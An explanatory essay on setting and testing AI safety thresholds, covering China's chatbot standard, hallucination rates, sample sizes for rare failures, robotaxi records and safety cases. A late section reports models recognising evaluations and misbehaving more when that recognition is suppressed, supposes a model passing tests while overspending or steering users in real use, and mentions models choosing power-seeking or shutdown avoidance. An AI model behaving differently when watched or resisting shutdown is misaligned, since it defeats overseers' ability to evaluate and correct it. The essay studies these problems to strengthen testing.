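China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), already sets numerical thresholds for chatbots. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued it, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 risks and describes three tests of a model's answers.

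| Test | Smallest allowed question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

For harmful content, people judge one sample of answers and software judges another. The standard requires the model to reach 90% on both, while the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. Providers are supposed to update the question banks at least once a month.

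Much of this standard measures something other than what most users would call safety. Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, as well as promoting terrorism or violence. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and harm to people's health, reputation or privacy. Two cover grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services such as medical information.

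A health app could do very badly on medicine and still pass. The question bank must include at least 20 questions on gross inaccuracy. If only 20 of its 2,000 questions cover this and the app gets them all wrong, the app's expected score falls by just one percentage point. The standard separately requires medical services to have protections that suit their level of risk, but it doesn't quantify this requirement.

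The question bank concentrates on risky subjects, so a model that just meets a 90% pass mark should give harmful answers in fewer than one in ten everyday conversations. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 resembled a test question, the model would give one harmful answer per 100,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 1,000 harmful answers a day. The test scores the model's raw output, so filters could make the finished product safer than its score suggests.

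TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2024. That version had the same 31 risks, and both versions bar providers from training on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Under the earlier version, providers also had to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but these most serious dangers were not among the 31 risks and so had no pass mark.

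Under the earlier version, companies assessed themselves and submitted a report when they registered a service. A company that writes its own questions can make them easy. In a note on their English version of the new standard, translators at Georgetown University doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

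Even so, the standard commits every covered company to the same written numbers, which outsiders can criticise.

### How moving the bar changes who passes

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test has 3,000 questions on health, law, business and other fields, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly, calculates the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all, and calls this the hallucination rate. "Guessing rate" is a more natural name, although a model may have been confident of its wrong answers.

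In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A standard could pass all, some or none of these four models:

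| Highest guessing rate allowed | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 60% | All four |
| 55% | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon |
| 20% | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon |
| 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 3% | None |

The results don't show which row is right. A regulator could set the bar in the wide gap between 11% and 50% to separate the better models from the worse ones, but that would not show that a rate of 11% is safe for someone asking about a drug.

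Whether a model meets the threshold can also depend on its settings. Carbon's 11% rate was at high reasoning effort, where the model does more work before it answers. At medium effort, its rate was 4%. With a limit of 10%, Carbon would pass at medium effort and fail at high effort.

The result also depends on whether wrong answers are measured as a share of all questions or only of those the model doesn't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest score on the test. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable's is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Since it doesn't answer 21% correctly, its guessing rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Opus 5.5 has a lower guessing rate, 50%, but its net score of 48 implies that it gets about 17%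 of all questions wrong. A limit of 55% on the guessing rate would pass Opus and fail Fable, even though Fable's users would see fewer wrong answers.

Companies may also measure hallucination differently. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. The following month, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for the same model on its own test. Both figures may be accurate, since they come from different tests, but a standard that said only "no more than 5% hallucinations" would let OpenAI choose the test it passes.

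### Why usefulness needs a threshold too

A low guessing rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model as a medical assistant. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a guessing rate of zero and pass every row of the table, and real models can come close. In September 2026, the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test was 1%, achieved by a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

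Artificial Analysis (2026) combines separate scores for accuracy and avoidance of guessing in its overall index, with accuracy counting twice as much. This works for a ranking, but in a standard it would let a product make up for reckless guessing by knowing more. Separate thresholds are safer. If a standard required at least 50% right answers and a guessing rate of no more than 20%, Carbon would pass with 58% and 11%. Argon, the most cautious of the four, would fail because it gets only 48% right.

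China's refusal tests follow the same logic. A chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the questions it should refuse but fail on those it should answer.

The heart-attack clause has the opposite loophole. An app that sent every user to hospital would score 1,000 out of 1,000. Suppose 20,000 users a year describe chest pain that is not an emergency. Sending them all to hospital would fill emergency departments needlessly, and users would soon learn to ignore the app. A second limit of 5% on false alarms would reduce the needless visits to at most 1,000 a year. The regulator has to choose the two limits together, because an app that raises fewer alarms will usually miss more heart attacks.

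### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) looks for unresolved problems at each of the usual stages of managing risk from frontier AI. At the planning stage, before they analyse the risks, organisations are supposed to decide how much risk they will accept. They then compare what they find with those criteria. This is harder for frontier AI because most standards for managing AI risk date from when a system did one job and its maker could set criteria for that job. The developer of a general model has to consider unintended uses, and experts disagree about many of the dangers.

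Better science would help with only part of the problem. Emergency doctors and statisticians can estimate how many heart attacks an app would miss under each limit. For an app with 100 million users, allowing one miss in 100 would mean about 500 missed heart attacks a year, one in 1,000 would mean 50, and one in 10,000 would mean 5. They can also estimate the extra false alarms and the cost of getting from 50 to 5. People would still have to judge whether 45 fewer misses a year are worth those false alarms and that cost.

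Developers know most about what is achievable and can warn a regulator that a test won't work, but they profit from a lax limit and so have a reason to prefer a pass mark that their products already reach. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard, along with state bodies and universities. Doctors may prefer a stricter limit, since they see the patients whom an app failed and seldom hear about those it sent to hospital in time.

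The Commons committee's view that government should decide the threshold, and answer to Parliament for it, seems the best available. Experts could publish the expected consequences of several limits, and ministers would have to choose a limit and defend it.

### People who did not choose the product

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from people's behaviour that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those they don't. Psychologists later found that other things, such as how much people dread a hazard, explain part of this difference.

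People may be owed a stricter limit than the one they tolerate. The moral argument for a stricter limit is that people who choose a product benefit from it and can stop using it, while a bystander may get no benefit and have no way to opt out. The example assistant also affects bystanders. A man with a broken hip may wait longer in an emergency department because the app sent too many healthy people there. A child with a fever has no say in whether a parent asks the app about it.

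The main objection to a stricter limit for bystanders is that a death is equally bad whoever dies. If the same money could prevent either two deaths among bystanders or five among users, spending it on bystanders to meet the stricter limit would lead to three more deaths. People who care only about the total will reject the stricter limit. Those who think it unfair to endanger some people for the benefit of others may accept a limited number of extra deaths.

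The argument also depends on users having a real choice. The woman with the tight chest decided to open the app, but if nobody has published its miss rate, she doesn't know what risk she accepted. That makes her choice a poor reason to protect her less than a bystander. It would be a better reason if the app told her how many heart attacks it misses and she could easily call a doctor instead. If her insurer makes her use the app before she can see a doctor, she has hardly chosen it, and by the Health and Safety Executive's ratio of ten to one, her limit should be one miss in 10,000.

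## What testing can and cannot show

A limit of one missed heart attack in 10,000 protects people only if someone can check whether an app meets it. The obvious way is to run many test conversations and count the misses. The number needed is easy to calculate and larger than most people would guess.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose an app misses a share *p* of heart attacks. The chance that it gets one test conversation right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent conversations right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run is convincing only if an app with a miss rate of *p* would seldom have one. Testers usually take "seldom" to mean no more than 5% of the time, which they call 95% confidence:

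(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. If the app misses one heart attack during the test, similar reasoning raises the minimum to about 4.7/*p*.

| Limit on the miss rate | Conversations needed with no misses | Conversations needed with one miss |
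|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

By the same rule, after *n* conversations without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. An app that has handled only 20 conversations involving heart attacks, all correctly, could be missing about one heart attack in seven.

A 95% confidence level means that an app whose miss rate is exactly at the limit will fail the test 19 times in 20 and pass with no misses once. If its maker can keep retaking the test with fresh conversations, the app has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A standard therefore has to count every attempt.

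The heart-attack clause for the example assistant requires 999 right answers out of 1,000. Passing it is far from proof that the app misses no more than one in 1,000. The table shows an app's chance of passing the clause and two longer tests.

| True miss rate | At most 1 miss in 1,000 | No misses in 3,000 | At most 5 misses in 10,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99% | 74% | Over 99% |
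| 1 in 2,000 | 91% | 22% | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 41% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

An app that misses twice as many heart attacks as the limit allows would pass under the original clause 41% of the time. The 3,000-conversation test would almost always fail that app, but it would also fail most apps that miss only half as many as the limit allows. The longest test is just as strict at the limit and much less likely to fail good apps, so careful makers also have a reason to want it.

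Running 10,500 conversations costs little, but having a doctor judge the answers would cost about $130,000, at five minutes per conversation and $150 an hour. At the same rate, a test with no failures would cost $375,000 for a limit of one in 10,000 and $37.5 million for a limit of one in a million. Payments are much cheaper to test because software can compare the clinic and the amount with what the user asked for, even though a limit of one mistake in 4,000 needs 12,000 test payments without a mistake.

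### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. In 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

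As a shortcut, they also considered fixing each bug as it turned up and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to find 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

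Butler and Finelli noted one exception that fits a health app. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail on each flight. If a system received only one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 1.3 years. The example assistant's users describe about 500 heart attacks a year, and a testing body could run thousands of such conversations overnight. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Most of the work in testing medical advice is judging the answers.

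Also in 1993, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it roughly even odds of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Tests alone can't support a claim that a program will run without failing for much longer than it has been tested.

The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

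Measuring a failure rate takes far more evidence than showing that it is below a limit, and it gets harder as a product gets safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Estimating a miss rate of one in 1,000 equally precisely would take about 96,000 test conversations.

Carmakers design cars to be safe before testing them, though. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who had reworked this calculation with colleagues, argued that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already have from the precautions in the car's design. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and the answer depends heavily on how confident people were at the start.

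A clean test result justifies much more confidence when it is added to other good evidence. Suppose an inspector thinks an app misses either one heart attack in 10,000 or one in 500, and then sees it miss none in 1,000 test conversations involving heart attacks. If the inspector considered the two rates equally likely before the test, there is still a 13% chance that the app has the higher one. If good evidence about the design had already reduced that chance to 5%, the test reduces it to below 1%.

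Mathematical proof, or formal verification, could in principle replace some testing. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, it is not generally achievable for large models. But it can work for the simpler software around a model. Programmers may be able to prove that the example assistant cannot send a payment above the user's cap, whatever the model does, which would make three million test payments unnecessary.

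### When the formula fails

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the test conversations are independent and come from the same mix as real ones. It also assumes that customers use the same version that was tested, and that whoever judges the answers notices every failure. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a test with no failures can be misleading.

Writing 3,000 different cases is slow, so a testing body might ask doctors to write 100 and have an AI model reword each one in 30 ways. If the app handles all 30 versions of a case alike, the body has effectively run only 100 tests. If the app then misses nothing, the result rules out miss rates above about 3%, not 0.1% as the body thought. Repeating one conversation many times has the same weakness, because it gives precise information about that conversation and very little about any other.

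Some users look for failures on purpose. Suppose a fraudster wants the assistant to pay a fake clinic, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working. By the same formula, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and a program can make that many in an afternoon. A fraudster who learns from each attempt will need fewer. Tests on ordinary conversations don't measure how well the product resists such people, so a standard also needs to require testers to attack the product deliberately, a practice companies call red-teaming.

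The people who use a product can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the app misses one in 2,000 heart attacks with typical symptoms and one in 50 with unusual ones, such as nausea and an aching back. If 1% of cases are unusual, it misses about one in 1,400 overall and meets a limit of one in 1,000. Then an insurer gives the app to its older members, and the share of unusual cases rises to 20%. The app now misses about one in 230. NIST describes evaluation results as time-bound for this reason, and notes that a system may work well in an evaluation but less well where people interact with it differently.

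Updates raise a similar problem, because test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose the app misses one heart attack in its 2,500th test conversation and the maker fixes the fault. Strictly, the count of conversations without a miss returns to zero, since the fix may have broken something else. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), a draft international specification, lists software updates and new data among the changes that can affect when testers should repeat their analysis. An app that changes every week can't go through 30,000 doctor-graded conversations each time, so a standard has to specify which changes need the full test and which need only a smaller one.

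The judges also make mistakes. If they overlook a share *m* of the misses, a clean run of *n* conversations rules out only miss rates above

3 / (*n*(1 − *m*))

If hurried doctors review 3,000 conversations and find no misses, but overlook 30% of the misses that occur, the result supports a limit of only about one miss in 700 conversations. The testing body would need about 4,300 conversations with no misses found to support a limit of one in 1,000.

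The body can estimate *m* by planting wrong answers among the real answers. If it plants 100 and the doctors catch 90, its best estimate of *m* is 10%, although the true figure could be as high as about 16%. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

An AI grader could reduce the doctors' work. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, a run of 30,000 conversations with no faults leaves doctors with 300 answers to check, which takes 25 hours instead of 2,500. But a grader built on the same model as the app may miss the same errors the app makes. If neither recognises that nausea and an aching back can mean a heart attack, the grader's miss rate, *m*, is close to 100% for those cases, and running more conversations will not reveal the fault. The testing body should therefore check the grader separately on each kind of case, particularly the rare ones.

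### What robotaxis have shown on the road

Since 2016, driverless taxi companies have gathered much of the evidence that Kalra and Paddock thought would take decades. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than those drivers would have had.

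A company's figures about itself deserve suspicion, but outsiders can check much of what Waymo reports. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the underlying data. Waymo raises the human figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

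The estimated reduction in injury crashes has also hardly changed as the evidence has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early analysis of 7.1 million miles that put the reduction at 80%. The mileage has since increased 38-fold.

Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Its total is now almost equal to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo infers that its cars will prevent deaths, based on their record on serious injuries, simulations of past fatal crashes and the fact that they don't speed or drive drunk. This is reasonable, but weaker evidence than a direct count.

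Tesla's cars may be very safe, but it would take many more miles of unsupervised driving to show it. In July 2026, Tesla cited more than 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the 3/*n* rule, this is consistent with a rate as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles, or about 8 per million. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have a 24% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

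A product with a good average record can also have a particular fault that the average doesn't show. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because they had kept passing school buses that were displaying flashing red lights or stop signs. Waymo had announced a recall over this fault in December 2025 and said that an update had already fixed it on every affected car. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

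Crash statistics would be a poor way to discover this fault, because passing a school bus usually harms nobody. The regulator learned of it from other evidence, including reports by schools. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, because each version has too few on its own. The total is therefore better evidence about how well the company has developed its cars over several years than about the current version.

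Chatbot makers have far more users than robotaxi companies but much less evidence of this kind. A crash is easy to recognise, the car's sensors record it, and police reports on human drivers provide a comparison. If the example assistant tells a woman with a heart attack to rest, she may reach hospital two days later and never mention the app. The maker's records would contain only a conversation that looked normal. To learn from real use, the maker would have to ask users what happened next or, with their consent, match conversations with hospital records.

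The number of users also affects how long it takes to collect cases. With 500 heart attacks a year among its users, the example assistant would need six years of complete follow-up to collect 3,000 cases. An app with 100 million users would have that many in about three weeks.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A pass-or-fail count leaves out how close an app came to failing. An app may give the right advice in all of 1,000 conversations and still have nearly given the wrong advice in some of them. Models choose their words partly at random, so running the same conversation again can produce a different answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use the information that the count leaves out.

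In one method, researchers measure how likely the model is to give a bad answer to each test question. They then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest questions and extend the trend to more questions than they have tested.

Suppose testers do this with 1,000 conversations about heart attacks. They find that the riskiest tenth go wrong at least 0.01% of the time, the riskiest hundredth at least 0.1%, and the riskiest thousandth at least 0.56%. The natural logarithms of these rates are about −9.2, −6.9 and −5.2, each three-quarters of the one before. If the pattern continues beyond the conversations they tested, the riskiest conversation in 10,000 will go wrong about 2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 5%.

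Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against much larger sets of questions, mostly requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In their main test of the riskiest single question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a product look safer than it is.

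A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten is too imprecise to decide whether an app passes. If the forecast is one miss in 10,000, the true rate could be one in 1,000, and a regulator might be choosing between those two limits. Forecasting is more useful as an early warning. The maker can hold an app back after a bad forecast, before anyone gets hurt, but still has to run the full test after a good one.

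Another difficulty is the amount of testing required. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific bad answer directly from the model. But an app can give bad advice about chest pain in countless wordings, so testers would have to run each conversation many times and judge all the answers. The forecasts also assume that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones. The researchers suggest drawing them from past use or a small trial release, but accept that attackers will adapt and people will find new uses for a product.

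### Why a good score may not carry over

The problems discussed so far come from tests that are too small or poorly matched to real use. A product's test score can also be inflated.

If test questions appear in the text a model learned from, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to handle new questions. This is called contamination. Suppose a model correctly answers every question it has seen before and 95% of new ones. If it has already seen 80% of the test, it will score 99%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public test. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the best models did about as well on both. Contamination doesn't inflate every score, but testers have to write new questions to find out which scores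 it has inflated.

Companies can also tune a product to a test without seeing the questions. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It came second, but the version that people could download ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before the launch.

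Testing many versions of a product raises the best score even if all are equally good. If 27 equally good versions take a test whose random error is typically one point, the best of them will score about two points too high on average. A standard can prevent this by requiring the company to name, before the test, the version it will sell.

Even an honestly reported safety score may measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on general tests, then compared it with the model's results on safety tests. Several popular safety tests, including a well-known one for truthfulness, mostly tracked general capability, though others, such as some tests of bias, did not. A company could report rising "safety" scores just because its models had become more capable. This may not matter much for a health app, since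 a model with more medical knowledge misses fewer heart attacks. It matters more for honesty or staying within instructions, where a more capable model could also do more damage.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Test conversations are often tidier than real ones and build up to an obvious temptation, such as an unguarded password. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that goes with this recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

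By early 2026, outside tests had become harder to interpret because a model might recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described a preliminary examination by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo did not consider the result much evidence either way.

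In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the conversations it doesn't recognise as tests count as evidence. If it recognises 80% of 3,000 test conversations, only 600 count, and finding no failures supports an upper limit of one failure in 200 conversations rather than one in 1,000. Testers can't calculate this limit reliably, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

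The risk that a model will behave better in tests than in ordinary use is smaller for the example assistant's medical advice than for its other duties. A model has no obvious reason to give better advice about chest pain in a test than in real life. But a model that has learned to behave well when tested could pass a test for overspending or steering users to partner clinics, and still do either in ordinary use.

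### What a demanding standard would ask for

A testing body should keep its questions private and replace them regularly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, already keeps the official questions for its chatbot safety benchmark secret. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge a test's quality, but the body can publish questions it no longer uses. For the heart-attack test, it should ask patients as well as doctors for material, since patients don't describe their symptoms the way textbooks do. Each important group of cases needs a minimum number of conversations. Showing that a product misses no more than one in 1,000 heart attacks with unusual symptoms takes 3,000 conversations about those symptoms alone, without a single miss.

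The body should test the whole product through ordinary accounts, with its instructions, filters and booking software in place. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and found that these affected how likely it was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Ordinary accounts also make a test harder to recognise, both for the model and for a company that might treat testers' traffic differently.

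Every published score should come with its margin of error. One miss in 1,000 conversations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 180 to one in 40,000. If one app misses one heart attack in 1,000 and another misses four, the fourfold difference could easily be chance. Two equally good apps with five misses between them would split them at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. A margin of error covers only chance, so the body should also publish how often its graders overlook mistakes and how many times the company has taken the test.

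The last requirement is staged release, in which a company releases a product to a small group of users first and to more people only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 10,000 people use the example assistant for a month. They will make about 1,700 payments, and if none goes wrong, that is evidence that the error rate for payments is at most about one in 570. But the expected number of heart attacks among these users is less than one, so the first stage could reveal almost nothing about the app's most dangerous fault.

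For updates, the maker can learn more from each stage by running the new version alongside the old one. Users see only the old version's answers, and doctors review the conversations in which only one version recommends emergency care. If that happens in one conversation in 1,000, the doctors would have 1,000 to read out of a million. They would find most of the heart attacks that the update has started to miss, but none that both versions miss. Finding those requires new test cases or reports from hospitals.

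## Turning evidence into an argument that a product is safe enough

After careful testing, the maker of the example assistant might have 12,600 graded conversations about heart attacks, a proof that the payment software enforces the spending cap, and reports from hospitals. None of these shows by itself that the app is safe enough to sell. Someone has to explain how they fit together and what they leave unanswered. Many industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

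Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Oil companies have had to write them for North Sea platforms since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Carmakers, the armed forces and the managers of high-rise buildings now write them too. Typically the regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how its plant or product meets it. This suits unusual systems, for which nobody could write a complete rulebook, but it also lets the operator choose the argument.

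A safety case has three layers. The claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the app misses no more than one heart attack in 1,000". The evidence is the test results and records. The argument, which is easy to leave out, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why invented conversations are a good guide to real ones. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case template for AI that links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument.

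Whoever writes the case must also record the doubts that could invalidate it, and keep it current from the first design until the last customer stops using the product. Changes in the model, the users or the known dangers can make a sound case wrong within months.

Safety cases are a recent idea in frontier AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and four colleagues proposed that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

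### A small case for the example assistant

The top claim has to state a use, a limit and a period. For the example assistant, it might be: "For three months after release, when adults in the United States describe a heart attack to the app in English, it will fail to advise emergency care in at most 1 in 1,000 cases." This claim doesn't cover children or Spanish speakers, so the maker can't use it to reassure them. False alarms and payments would need separate claims.

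Four sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| In testing, graders find a miss in no more than one in 1,200 conversations | 5 misses in 12,600 conversations | An app with a higher rate would do this well only about 5% of the time |
| Graders catch at least five misses in six | They caught 90 of 100 planted wrong answers | Worse graders would do this well less than 5% of the time |
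| The test conversations resemble real ones | The mix of symptoms matches hospital records | People describe symptoms to an app much as they do to a nurse |
| Customers use the version that the testing body examined | The maker's release records | Any change to the model, instructions or filter would appear in the records |

If graders find one miss per 1,200 conversations but catch only five of every six misses, the true rate is one in 1,000, which is just within the limit.

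The case also needs a fifth claim, that nothing else could make the app miss heart attacks. For example, the app might give the right advice only in its ninth message, after a frightened user has closed it. A complete list of such dangers is hard to make, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

Engineers call a doubt that would break the argument a defeater. A serious one here is that the hospital records include only the heart attacks that hospitals recognised. They leave out people who mistake a heart attack for food poisoning and stay at home, who are especially likely to ask an app. An app that misses one in 2,000 typical cases and one in 50 unusual ones could pass a test in which only 1% of cases were unusual. If 10% of real cases were unusual, it would miss about one in 400 overall, and the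 top claim would be false even though every test result was genuine.

The maker could look for better evidence, perhaps from medical studies that follow a whole population and find the heart attacks nobody noticed at the time. It could change the app to always give emergency advice for nausea with an aching back, though this would cause more false alarms. Or it could weaken the top claim to one in 400 and see whether the regulator accepts that. It shouldn't remove the doubt from its argument just to meet a deadline.

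### How small doubts add up

Suppose the testing body is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims and 95% sure that nothing else matters. The argument needs all five to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The five claims are probably not independent. A maker that chose its test conversations carelessly may have kept careless release records too. If the body knows nothing about how the claims depend on each other, it can say only that the probability that all five are true is between 75% and 95%. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations, and each claim is false in five of them. The argument fails in 5 of the 100 if all the claims are false in the same five situations, and in 25 if no two claims are false in the same situation.

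Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use both calculations in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their method for building and checking such cases. They multiply the confidence in independent claims, and otherwise add up the doubts as a cautious limit. More claims make the result worse quickly:

| Claims the argument needs | Confidence if each is 95% sure and independent | Lowest possible confidence | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall, if independent |
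|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 0% | 99.95% |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small fragment of a safety case arguing that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment as a whole required 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They doubted that anyone could be that sure of judgements about future events, and a full case would have many more parts.

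This matters a great deal for a high bar. Suppose the app misses one heart attack in 1,000 if the top claim is true and one in 50 if it is false. With 77% confidence in the claim, the expected miss rate is

0.77 × 1/1,000 + 0.23 × 1/50 ≈ 1/190

A claim of one in 10,000, held with the same confidence, would improve this only to about one in 210, because almost all of the expected misses come from the chance that the argument is wrong. A regulator that tightens the limit tenfold without asking for a better argument will gain very little.

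Some doubts are easy to reduce. If a test finds no misses, showing that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. But no number of test conversations will make anyone 99% sure that the list of dangers is complete.

A separate line of argument can reduce the remaining doubt. If the maker also followed up real users and found few missed heart attacks, that evidence would not depend on invented conversations. If two arguments for the same claim each leave 20% doubt and their flaws are unrelated, together they leave 4%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that cases built this way might need less extreme confidence in each part, but they did not show this for AI.

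### What AI safety cases leave out

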